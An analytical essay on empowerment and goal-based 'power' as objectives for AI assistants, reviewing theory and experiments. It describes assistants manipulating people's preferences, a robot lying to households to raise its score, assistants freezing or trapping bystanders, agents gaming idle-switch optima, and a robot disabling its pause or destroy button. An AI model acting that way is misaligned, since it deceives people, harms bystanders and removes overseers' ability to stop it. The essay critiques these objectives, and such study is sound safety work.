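Amartya Sen and the social theorist Jon Elster showed that people's wishes can shrink even when no tyrant is manipulating them. Elster compared these wishes, called adaptive preferences, to the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Sen pointed out that people who have long lived with poverty or oppression may learn to want very little, so their contentment is poor evidence of what they are able to do.

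Measures based on a person's actual goals have the same fault. If someone in the corridor wants to be in cell 4, an assistant can raise their attainable utility from 0 to 1 either by opening the door or by persuading them that they would rather stay in cell 2.

Counting possible goals avoids this. Persuasion then doesn't change the score, because the person can still reach only two cells until someone opens the door. The assistant also doesn't need to work out whether a preference is adaptive.

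But this only removes the reward for taking wishes away, and gives the assistant no reason to leave them alone. Suppose a man spends his evenings listening to music when he could be learning skills that would help with many other goals. If the assistant removes his love of music and he learns those skills instead, his score goes up. "Hear a concert" stays on the list of possible goals, and he still gets full credit for it because he could go if he wanted to.

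Heitzig and Potham mention a middle course, in which the AI weights each possible goal by how likely it currently thinks the person is to have it. This would probably make the AI more useful, but it would also bring back Berlin's problem. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the person in the corridor wants cell 4 and a 10% chance that they want cell 2. With the door shut, the weighted score is 0.1, and persuading them to reverse those preferences raises it to 0.9.

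### Holding the person's character fixed

Cannell's conservative idea of humanity is one possible fix. To add up a person's power over time, an AI has to identify the same person in the future it predicts. If it turned people into something unrecognizable, Cannell would call this a failure to recognize their future selves, not a failure of empowerment. The fix therefore depends on the rule the AI uses to recognize someone.

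Suppose the rule lists 100 traits, and a person counts as the same if at least 95 have not changed since the year before. The AI can change five traits a year and replace the whole character in 20 years. If the rule instead compares people with how they were on a fixed date, a ten-year-old girl has to keep 95 of her traits for life. After a sixth change, such as a religious conversion, she would count as no longer existing and so have no empowerment. The AI would therefore resist that change as strongly as it would resist her death. The designer has to choose the traits and the threshold, and so has to decide which parts of a character matter.

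People may also have no finished character to preserve. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layers that people keep building through experience, including their interactions with AI.

Harms suggested a softer version as a stopgap: penalize an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. This penalty treats education and manipulation alike, and Harms admits that it would discourage an AI from teaching someone the history of philosophy. It would also discourage the AI from protecting someone from a cult that would otherwise have recruited them, and could even reward the AI for recruiting them itself.

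A better baseline might be what the person would conclude after unlimited time to think in good conditions. Education would then move people towards those conclusions, and manipulation away from them. Byrnes considers this option in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, but questions whether such reflection has a definite result, since a person given infinite time might go mad. The baseline also works better for changes that come from learning than for drift and transformation, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes from learning.

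### Penalizing false beliefs

Heitzig and Potham propose penalizing their robot when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own predictions. The penalty is a divergence, which measures in bits how far apart two probability distributions are. If each household behind the dike thinks a given neighbour has a 10% chance of coming, when the true chance is 90%, the divergence is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits. Suppose the robot maximizes power minus w times the divergence, where the designer sets w and so decides how much power justifies a lie. If the lie adds 1 bit of power, the robot will lie whenever w is below 0.39.

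The penalty also has the benefit of giving the robot a reason to tell people what it knows about one another. But it misses lies that create expectations which then come true. Suppose two neighbours would each help repair a bridge if they expected the other to come, and the robot falsely tells each that the other has promised to. Both come, so their beliefs about each other's behaviour were correct and the penalty is zero.

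This repair separates education from manipulation by whether people end up with accurate beliefs. A penalty on every kind of false belief would catch more manipulation, but an assistant could still talk the woman out of her voyage by telling her carefully selected true stories about shipwrecks.

One response is to require that the AI have no stake in what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well but rejects it, because a good teacher has to care whether the pupil understands, and what people believe affects what they want. This objection seems too strong for ordinary teaching, since a teacher can try hard to explain how ships sink without caring whether the pupil goes to sea. Such neutrality is harder for an AI that maximizes the pupil's future power, because the pupil's wishes affect its score.

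### Asking first

In the comments on Cannell's essay, JenniferRM proposed that the AI ask for consent. Like the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, it would notice when someone seemed to be trying to empower themselves and ask whether they wanted help. The person's consent to a change would then distinguish education from manipulation.

The person has to agree beforehand because, as Byrnes notes, a successfully brainwashed person is happy about it afterwards. But someone who agrees beforehand can only predict how the change will affect them. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that manipulation with consent is guidance, therapy or coaching. Another replied that some people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them. Requiring consent beforehand would also exclude much of education, since few children agree to learn to read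 before someone starts teaching them.

The AI can also influence whether the woman consents. If its score rises when she becomes thriftier, it has the same reason to get her to agree as it had to change her without asking.

Researchers have tried to make consent more precise by looking at meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use them to separate permissible preference change from manipulation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a recommender system could respect users' autonomy by learning how they want their tastes to develop. It would have to learn which methods they accept as well as which results they want. A man may wish he wanted to exercise but still refuse to let a machine alter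 his brain to bring that about. An AI can also change meta-preferences, so the same problem applies to them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either tends to allow undesirable influence or is too cautious.

Byrnes suspects that no precise definition of manipulation exists, or at least none that would help in designing an AI. Byrnes thinks we call people manipulated when we trace their actions back to someone else's will, which we imagine as having no earlier cause. An AI that could predict people well would see causes behind all their wishes, so the distinction between manipulated and unmanipulated actions might stop constraining it. People also tend to describe influence they approve of as counsel and influence they dislike as manipulation.

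Some cases are clear without a definition, however. Secretly drugging someone is not education, nor is lying to them about what a procedure will do. Designers could prohibit such methods one by one, but they would also have to decide on less clear cases, such as an AI choosing to tell someone a true story because it would make them stay at home.

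## What tests of empowering assistants have shown

In the main experiments so far, assistants trained to empower someone could do little more than move boxes, pass ingredients or finish lines of code. They often helped, as when the copilot steadied the lunar lander and the assistant held a door open for the leader. But these test environments contained almost nothing irrelevant to the person's goals, so the assistants had few ways to raise their empowerment score without helping.

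### Estimating influence by comparing predictions

The current line of work begins with *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which deals with a practical problem. Du and colleagues' method, AvE, estimates empowerment by simulating random actions, and this stops working in large worlds. The newer method learns from experience instead. It trains neural networks to pick out, from a batch of states, the one that really followed a given moment. One network sees the person's latest action and the other does not. The difference between their scores approximates

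log₂ [p(future state | current state, person's action) / p(future state | current state)].

If a future state has a probability of 0.8 after one action but only 0.2 on average, the difference in log probability is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average of this difference over actions and future states is the effective empowerment, and the assistant learns by trial and error to keep it high.

In the first test, a simulated person walked to a goal in a small grid while the assistant moved blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as AvE but learned more slowly. On harder versions, with up to ten blocks, the new method did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

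The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve dishes together. A program trained to imitate other players' behaviour played the person's role. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens. The "reward inference" assistant tries to work out what the person wants.

| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
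| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. Neither of the other trained assistants clearly beat the random one in any kitchen, so they were weak baselines.

The paper also gives a theorem that links empowerment to reward. If J is the person's average reward and β measures how consistently they choose better actions, then

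J ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment).

If the theorem holds, an assistant cannot score highly without also giving people some of what they want. The theorem assumes that people tend to choose actions with higher expected reward and can eventually reach any state, and that the discount factor is close enough to 1. The main experiments used a discount factor of 0.9, which looks ahead about ten steps. One step of the proof also tightens an upper bound without justification, which makes the result less certain.

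The theorem assumes that every way of spreading a person's rewards over the states is equally likely. A high score therefore guarantees a result only on average, across goals that include the positions of idle switches. The researchers note that other distributions would need a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want. Whoever supplied that correction would have to judge what matters. The researchers also warn that an assistant with this objective might stand in the way of a family having a child, because parents can travel to fewer places on holiday.

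### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues turned effective empowerment into a much simpler training rule, which is that the assistant should write predictable text for the programmer. They consider the information that a programmer's next token (a word or part of a word) carries into the later text. This information cannot exceed the token's entropy, which measures how hard the token is to predict, and it equals the entropy if the later text still contains the token, as a program file normally does. Writing predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence.

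Training the assistant starts with cutting a finished program at a random point and using a language model to estimate how likely the original continuation is. The assistant learns to write the longest opening stretch of that continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and then to stop. If the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running products are 0.95, 0.86 and 0.43. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant writes two tokens and leaves the third to the programmer. The method needs no ratings from users, and in the experiments even the example programs came from a language model.

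Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 programming problems, with another language model as the programmer. The new assistant did better than the alternatives in all six comparisons. In the most favourable comparison, the programmer solved 17.6% of the problems with the new assistant and 7.0% with the best alternative; in the least favourable, it solved 21.8% and 19.8%. The alternatives included assistants trained to write continuations of fixed or random length, so brevity alone does not explain the gain. None of the comparisons included the simulated programmer working alone.

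Eighteen people then each worked on one of two short Python problems. They spent up to 25 minutes without help and then up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant had the empowerment training, with the threshold lowered to about 6%. The other was the same language model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

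Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the empowerment-trained assistant more than the other assistant (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but this result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, a 31% higher acceptance rate.

Ellis and colleagues think people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work, but people may also just dislike interruptions. The empowerment-trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants therefore accepted fewer of its suggestions in total, about 17 each against 21. A third assistant that suggested equally little, but ended its suggestions at arbitrary points, would have helped to separate the two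 explanations.

The published results also don't rule out an assistant that succeeds by leaving people trivial decisions while making important ones for them. The training rule measures how predictable a choice is, not how much it matters. Suppose a programmer has to name a variable and would be equally happy with any of 32 names. Each name has a probability of about 3%, so the assistant stops and leaves the decision to them. Next they have to choose between two ways of storing customers' passwords. Nine programmers in ten choose the first, so the assistant gives it a probability of 90% and writes it, but this project needs the second. Unless the programmer notices and rejects the suggestion, the assistant will have made the important decision for them.

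Preferences and acceptance rates might not reveal this, because a programmer who overlooks the password decision may be satisfied. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. A better check would give programmers requirements, some of them unusual, that the assistant can't see, and test whether the finished programs meet them. The simulated study comes closer than the human one, because it counted programs that passed their tests. For the human participants, Ellis and colleagues report preferences, acceptances and deletions, but not how many solved the problem.

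### What happens to bystanders

Even an assistant that gives its user options worth having may take options away from someone else. Yang and colleagues call this bystander disempowerment. They add up a bystander's effective empowerment over time with the trained assistant and with a reference assistant in the same world. They count the bystander as disempowered if the total is lower with the trained assistant.

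The theorem concerns actions that raise the user's score and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting loss to the bystander exceeds any gains the bystander makes in other ways, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. This result is close to simple arithmetic and doesn't predict how often the condition holds.

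Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of five-by-five worlds with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal, which reappears elsewhere when they reach it. The assistant serves only the user. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and compared an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment with one that inferred and pursued the user's goal. The baseline was an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

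| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Pursues user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant had a body and needed to stand next to a box to move it. When it could move any box, the empowerment-maximizing assistant harmed bystanders much less often. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user and so gets in the bystander's way less. They explain the last row by saying that the goal-pursuing assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander. The empowerment-maximizing assistant has less reason to do this because its calculations already include the bystander moving at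 random.

The percentages show how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much they lost. Rates near 50% are hard to interpret, because an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders might do slightly worse than the reference in about half the layouts. But some of the recorded behaviour was clearly harmful. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

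One remedy is for the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where serving the user alone had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. A sum also lets one person's gain offset the other's loss. If the user goes from 2 bits to 5 and the bystander from 2 bits to none, the total rises from 4 to 5. Weighting the two people differently would change the result, but choosing the weights means deciding whose options matter more.

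### Why these tests seldom meet degenerate optima

The assistants in these studies could not install a panel of switches or make the world hypersensitive. In Disempower-Grid, such a panel would not have changed the estimate of empowerment anyway, because the estimate depends only on where the person is standing. It also covers just three steps and measures only the influence of the person's first move, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of moves available. The coding assistant's training rule covers one token at a time. These horizons are too short for the studies to reproduce the case of the woman who saves all her life and never takes her voyage.

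A weak optimizer can also miss a degenerate optimum. Suppose an assistant has five possible actions and can build a switch only by taking ten correct actions in a row. A random sequence would succeed about once in ten million attempts. Yang and colleagues trained each assistant for 1.25 million steps, so in that time it would probably never build a switch unless it was rewarded for partial progress. It would open doors instead, and its objective would appear to be good.

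In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a stronger optimizer and a richer world to test agents that maximize their own empowerment, not a person's. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, their agent gathered materials, made tools, fought off enemies and built shelters without any reward for doing so. It unlocked seven or eight achievements per game, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that also used no outside reward.

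They obtained this result by counting only the agent's inventory toward its score. If health and hunger had counted too, the agent could have raised its score by learning to control them precisely, including by learning to make itself less healthy. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot moved around an arena, and all 42 variables describing the robot and a ball counted. One version of the method got high scores from tiny movements that accomplished nothing, and two older methods barely moved the robot. Ji and colleagues therefore also tracked practical results, such as the robot's distance from the ball in a version of the test where only the ball's position counted.

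Restricting the variables worked, but the researchers could do it because they already knew which behaviour interested them. Similarly, a designer has to know that a switch panel is idle before leaving it out of the state description.

### A test that could expose them

A better test would make the assistant choose between real help and adding options that do nothing, with too little time for both. Suppose a person in a hall wants to get into one of four locked rooms, but the assistant doesn't know which. The assistant has 20 minutes. Unlocking a room takes five minutes, and installing a switch that controls nothing takes one. If the state description includes the switches and the horizon is long enough to set them all, the possible plans score as follows.

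| Rooms unlocked | Switches installed | Empowerment | Chance that the person can enter the room they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.3 bits | 100% |
| 3 | 5 | 7.0 bits | 75% |
| 2 | 10 | 11.6 bits | 50% |
| 1 | 15 | 16.0 bits | 25% |
| 0 | 20 | 20.0 bits | 0% |

For exact empowerment, the table already shows which plan scores highest. An experiment would be useful for testing learned estimates, objectives that combine empowerment with a task, and proposed repairs. The tester should train assistants of increasing strength on the same objective and record both the score and the person's success. If the score keeps rising while success falls, the assistant has found a degenerate optimum. An assistant that has not yet discovered the switches would unlock all four rooms, so stopping the test at that point would make the objective look safer than it is.

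The same world could include other temptations, such as a machine that rearranges the furniture in response to tiny movements, a second resident whose door the assistant can block, and a way to talk the person out of leaving. Some goals, such as leaving the building for good, should use up options, to test whether the assistant lets people go. The person should also have to learn the controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two possible goals that gives people what they want 90% of the time. If someone swaps its outcomes, an observer can infer the person's goal from what happens just as well as before, at 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Real people might notice the swap and adapt, which a simulated person with fixed habits cannot do.

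Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also suggest comparing how often people reach the goal they are pursuing with how often the same outcomes would satisfy a goal picked at random. These rates are 100% and 25% with all four rooms unlocked, and both are zero with only switches. A tester can estimate both rates from records that show which goal each person had and which goals each outcome satisfied. The tester must still choose the list of goals. If the list included every setting of the 20 switches, the assistant that left all four rooms locked would pass almost every time.

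## Counting the goals a fallible person can reach

A list of possible goals can also be the basis of the score itself. The most developed attempt to repair empowerment as a measure takes this approach. Heitzig and Potham proposed it in August 2025 and published a revised derivation a year later. Their measure counts the goals a person could reach, given that people make mistakes, misjudge one another and struggle to choose among many options.

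### From goals to bits

In this theory, a goal is a set of states of the world. "Live by the sea" is the set of all states in which the person lives by the sea, whatever else is true in them. A person's capability for goal g in state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if s is already in g, and γ × E[C(s′, g)] otherwise.

Here s′ is the next state and γ, a number just below 1, is a discount for delay. Capability is 0 if everything ends before the person reaches the goal. If γ is 0.99, someone who has a 90% chance of reaching a goal in exactly three steps has a capability of 0.9 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.87.

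The average E covers what this person would do if they had goal g, what other people would do, and what the robot does. The robot's behaviour has to be the same for every g, because it doesn't know which goal the person has. Individual power adds up the capabilities and takes a logarithm:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, with the sum over all goals in the goal set.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, each of which fixes part of it:

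- Power is label-neutral. It rises when any goal becomes more attainable, an unreachable goal adds nothing, and goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher. Power must then be an increasing function F of a sum Σ f(C), with the same f for every goal.
- Making a more attainable goal still more attainable, at the equal expense of a less attainable one, increases power. This makes f curve upwards.
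- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change the ranking of situations. Only a power law, f(C) = C^ζ, passes this test, and the upward curve requires ζ to be above 1.
- Power adds up across independent parts of life. If the sum is X for one part and Y for another, the sum for both together is X × Y, so F(XY) must equal F(X) + F(Y). This makes F a logarithm.

The axioms for capability narrow the options less, leaving a family of possible formulas. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest and call the choice pragmatic.

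They favour ζ = 2 for reasons of symmetry. A person who can choose any of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits. If chance picks the outcome and all k are equally likely, the score is log₂(k × (1/k)^ζ), which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2. Negative scores therefore describe people at the mercy of events. The slippery fork shows the difference from empowerment, if each path is a goal and we ignore delay:

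| Chance of ending up on the intended path | Empowerment | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.85 bits | 0.70 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | −1 bit |

Heitzig and Potham prove that when ζ is 1, power is never below empowerment for a perfectly rational person making a single choice whose outcomes are the goals. Power is then log₂ Σ max P(outcome | action), where the maximum is over actions. Information theorists call this quantity maximal leakage, and *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) defines it by how much an observed output can improve someone's chance of guessing a secret. When ζ is 2, power is at least the maximum of I(A; S) − H(S|A). Empowerment maximizes only the first term, and the second subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known.

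The relation does not hold for people who make mistakes. High empowerment does not guarantee them any power, because mistakes count against power but not against empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high power does guarantee some empowerment, even for fallible people, provided no outcome satisfies two goals. For instance, anyone who can attain each of two goals 90% of the time must have at least 0.53 bits of empowerment.

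### Adding up people and moments

To combine individuals, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), with the sum over people.

The number ξ sets how much weight the least powerful people get. With ξ = 1, an assistant no longer gains by raising a user from 2 bits to 5 while reducing a bystander from 2 bits to none, because P falls from 1 to −0.04.

The 2025 paper uses ξ = 1 because no gain to another person can then make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. But this protects the person only against gains to one other person. If three people have 1 bit each, the robot can raise P by reducing one of them to zero, as long as the other two each end up with more than 2 bits. Under the general rule in the 2026 paper, the last choice is safe against gains to k others if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting it against gains to everyone else on Earth would take a ξ of about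 33.

The robot then combines present and future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ], with the sum over future steps t.

The axioms allow three ways of adding up power over time and three ways of handling uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham choose the ones that make the robot prefer steady power to power that comes and goes, and certain power to a gamble.

The only experiment, in the 2025 paper, placed a simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way without guessing where the person wanted to go. The possible goals were the open cells of a small grid, so the robot had no useless options to offer.

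### How long a menu should be

Empowerment goes up with every distinct option. Suppose instead that a person faces k options, wants exactly one of them, and picks it with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

The number β measures how reliably people choose. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at β = 3 they pick the right one of two options 95% of the time. Power is then log₂ k + ζ log₂[e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]. Its slope is zero when 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), which gives a best menu size of

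k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19.

| Options | Chance of choosing the right one | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.00 bits | 0.86 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 bits | 1.51 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9.97 bits | −1.36 bits |

This improves on a measure that favours a thousand options, but 19 still seems too many. At the best menu size, the person gets the wrong thing almost half the time for any reasonably large β when ζ = 2. With ζ = 3, the best menu has nine or ten options, and the person chooses correctly about 70% of the time. How often people should get the right thing depends on what they would prefer, and the symmetry argument for ζ = 2 doesn't address their preferences.

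### Asking back and keeping promises

A model that includes mistakes also gives the robot a reason to check its orders. Suppose a person wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The robot commits to acting only after hearing the same order k times in a row, and starts again if the answers conflict. With γ at 0.99, the person's capability for what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it asks for one. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham got two confirmations because their formula left out the delay of the first round. Both calculations assume that mistakes are independent, so they don't account for someone who has misunderstood what A involves and will confirm it each time.

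Similarly, the goal-based measure gives a robot a reason to explain itself and make binding promises. Suppose the robot can do A or B and the person has two unlabelled buttons. If the robot simply does A, the person has 0 bits of power. If it secretly plans to do A for one button and B for the other, the person has to guess, gets either goal half the time, and has −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels, a rational person has 1 bit. Empowerment is 1 bit with or without labels, so a robot that maximized it could respond to gestures according to a random table.

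But the promise has to be binding, because the robot still has a reason to stall once someone has ordered an irreversible action. The objective leads the robot to make commitments if it can, but designers have to supply whatever stops it from breaking them.

The same robot can gain from misleading people about one another, as it did with the households behind the dike. The 2025 paper gives a numerical example with two people, who each have one goal and can either cooperate or not. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If neither does, each has a chance of 1/6. Each person does better by cooperating if the other won't, and by not cooperating if the other will. With accurate beliefs, one of them therefore cooperates and the other takes advantage. If the robot convinces both that the other won't cooperate,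 both do. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this lie raises P by 1.5 bits, from −3.3 to −1.8. It also makes both people too pessimistic, since each thinks their chance is 1/3 when it is 3/4.

### Buttons that the robot may disable

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether their robot would let people pause or destroy it. A working button for doing either gives a person an additional ability, which adds to their power. But pausing the robot takes away its help temporarily, and destroying it does so permanently.

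Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot discounts the future by 1% a step. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 calculations, the robot keeps the pause button working if it estimates that the person will press it less than about one time in eleven, and disables it otherwise. For the destroy button, their approximate formula gives a limit of about one time in a thousand.

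The 2025 paper has a similar calculation for a pill that would put someone into a permanent coma. A robot with the same discount rate, dealing with a person who can attain about 100 goals, would hand over the pill only if the chance of their taking it at any step were below about one in a million. Few people will object to that, but the same rule applies in all three cases, and it gives people a drastic option only if they are unlikely to want it. The pause button would stop working for someone who reached for it often because they had good reason to distrust the robot.

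Heitzig and Potham list refusing to be destroyed or paused among the possibly undesirable effects of their objective. The problem shrinks if people can manage without the robot, because a pause then does little harm. They suggest making the robot assume a small probability, at each step, that it will break down or even turn against human power. It would then have a reason to avoid making people dependent on it.

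### Soft maximization

Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some subtle aspects of power, and full maximization might drive those to terrible values. They therefore want the robot to choose actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely:

probability of action a ∝ 2^(βᵣQ(a)).

Q(a) is the long-term power, in bits, that the robot expects after action a, and βᵣ sets how strongly the robot favours actions with higher Q(a). In the experiment βᵣ was 5, so the robot was 32 times as likely to choose an action with a Q one bit higher than the alternative's.

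This helps when a bad action scores only slightly higher than a good one. An advantage of 0.1 bits makes the bad action only 1.4 times as likely as the good one. But a degenerate optimum can score much higher than a good action. If a plan to install switches scores 10 bits higher than a plan to unlock doors, the odds are 2⁵⁰ to 1 that the robot installs the switches. Setting βᵣ to 0.1 would bring the odds down to 2 to 1, but the robot would then act almost at random in everything else.

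Randomness also has risks. The 2025 paper describes a robot that opens a series of boxes of switches, gives a person the switches whose labels they can read, and keeps the rest, which are more numerous. It ends up with more power than the person, although it never sought power for itself. If a few of the switches would destroy the world, a softly maximizing robot has some chance of flipping one. At βᵣ = 5, an action that scores 3 bits worse than the best one has odds of 1 to 32,768. If such an action is available at each of 10,000 decisions, the robot has about a 26% chance of taking it at least once. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot should plan as if it were more error-prone than it is, so that it stops opening boxes sooner.

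### The earlier cases again

In the scrambled city, the person at the panel has 20 bits of empowerment and no idea what any setting will do. If each of the 2²⁰ arrangements is a goal, they have a 2⁻²⁰ chance of reaching any given one. With ζ = 2, their power is

log₂(2²⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰) = −20 bits.

Teaching them the rule would raise this score from −20 to +20 but add nothing to their empowerment. The −20 assumes that the city's present arrangement is not one of the goals. But the 2026 paper requires every state to satisfy some goal, so the person has already attained one. Their score is therefore just above zero, and teaching them the rule still adds 20 bits.

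The spelling corrector also scores well. Suppose the goals are 50,000 words, and a typist gets the intended word 90% of the time without the corrector and 99% with it. The corrector raises their power from 15.3 bits to 15.6, although it cuts their empowerment by two-thirds. But both results depend on the goal set. If every string of ten characters were a goal, the corrector would make nearly all of them unreachable.

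The goal set also determines whether the idle switches score higher than the open routes. In the example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, none of the four goals involves the board of seven switches, so the board alone leaves the person with a power of minus infinity, while opening the routes gives them 2 bits. But if every final outcome is a goal, including each arrangement of the switches, a person who makes no mistakes gets 6 bits from the board and 2.3 from opening the routes.

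The neutrality axiom requires the formula to treat a goal about a switch the same as a goal about a home. The additivity axiom means that each unconnected switch adds one full bit, as it did for empowerment, so the prisoner with twenty switches again scores 20 bits.

Allowing for mistakes barely helps, because the penalty for long menus applies to each decision separately. With β = 3, a single dial with 1,048,576 positions scores −11.3 bits. Twenty separate switches offer the same number of settings but score 17.2 bits, because the person makes twenty easy decisions instead of one very hard one. A robot with this objective would therefore split its idle options into many small choices. Two idle switches score higher than a choice among 100 careers (1.7 bits against 1.5) if the person is equally error-prone in both. People may take more care over careers, and the theory allows β to vary with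 the situation, but somebody then has to estimate β for each kind of choice.

Random detail creates the opposite problem. The screen of twenty flickering pixels, which raised the reachable-state count and left empowerment unchanged, lowers power by 20 bits if ζ = 2 and the goal set distinguishes the patterns, since the person now reaches any particular combination of life and pattern only one time in a million. Turning off the screen therefore raises power as much as installing twenty perfect switches. A robot could likewise raise someone's score by stilling the leaves outside their window or keeping strangers off their street, even if they had never minded either.

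### Where the judgements enter

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that designers can misspecify or manipulate the goal set, for example because some kinds of goal come in many more variants than others. Suppose a list has 31 goals about watching particular television channels and one about practising a religion, all of them attainable. Banning the religion lowers a person's score by 0.05 bits, while removing 16 of the channels lowers it by one bit. Heitzig and Potham also consider making every state a goal instead of using a list. Designers would then no longer choose the goals, but their choice of how to describe states would affect the score in the same way. They name the fineness of the world model as a possible source of faults. Under this measure, each extra yes-or-no detail in the model can add as much as one bit if people control it and subtract as much as one bit if they don't.

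The behaviour model contains habits, social norms and people's expectations of one another, which Heitzig and Potham describe as the only parts of the world model with much meaning built into them. Suppose a woman could travel to any of eight towns, but by custom women never go to four of them alone. If the model predicts that she would keep to the custom even if she wanted to go, those four towns aren't counted, so she has 2 bits and a robot gains nothing by offering her a ticket to any of them. If the model predicts that she would break the custom for something she wanted, she has 3 bits with a ticket. Observation may not show which prediction is right, because nobody has seen what she would do with a goal she has never had. Heitzig and Potham also shaped the model to get the robot behaviour they wanted. Their 2025 version assumes that people expect the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't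 ruled out. They chose this assumption because it leads the robot to make promises, not because it is realistic.

Most of the numbers in the formulas express preferences too, and the 2026 paper openly calls all of these normative:

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|
| ζ | Favours a few reliable goals over many uncertain ones |
| ξ | Gives more protection to the least powerful people |
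| η | Evens out power over time |
| ρ | Makes the robot more averse to uncertainty about future power |
| γ | Gives more weight to goals that take a long time to reach |
| γᵣ | Gives more weight to people's power in the distant future |

These choices can reverse a decision. If one person can attain either of two goals with certainty and another can attain each of four goals 60% of the time, the first has less power when ζ is close to 1 but more when ζ is 2. Heitzig and Potham accept that the degree of inequality aversion they ask for may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. They also expect difficulty in deciding who counts as human and in comparing populations of different sizes.

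Above all, they call for others to make a thorough and independent attempt to break the whole approach. Their main worry is a robot whose world model is convenient but wrong, especially about how people behave. If people's β is really 2 but the model sets it at 4, the robot offers them 54 options and predicts that they will choose correctly half the time, when they will do so only 12% of the time. The robot's own score remains excellent throughout. Heitzig, Ruiz-Serra and Gavenčiak have since taken up a related danger. They don't claim that power is a safe objective by itself, and a companion manuscript examines how a system that maximizes what people can attain could game the choice of goals it is scored on.

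## Weighting options by quality, difference or importance

A designer who drops the neutrality axiom from Heitzig and Potham's measure can give some options more weight than others. An option's weight could depend on whether anyone would choose it, how much it differs from the alternatives, how important it is in human life, or how likely people are to want it. This section tests each proposal on three familiar cases: the panel of idle switches, the second bus and the rotten apple.

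### Options that a reasonable person might want

Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, proposed ignoring options that nobody could sensibly want. They start with every preference ordering that a reasonable person in the chooser's position might have. An option is significant in a menu if it ranks strictly above every other option there in at least one of these orderings. Adding an option to a menu increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged.

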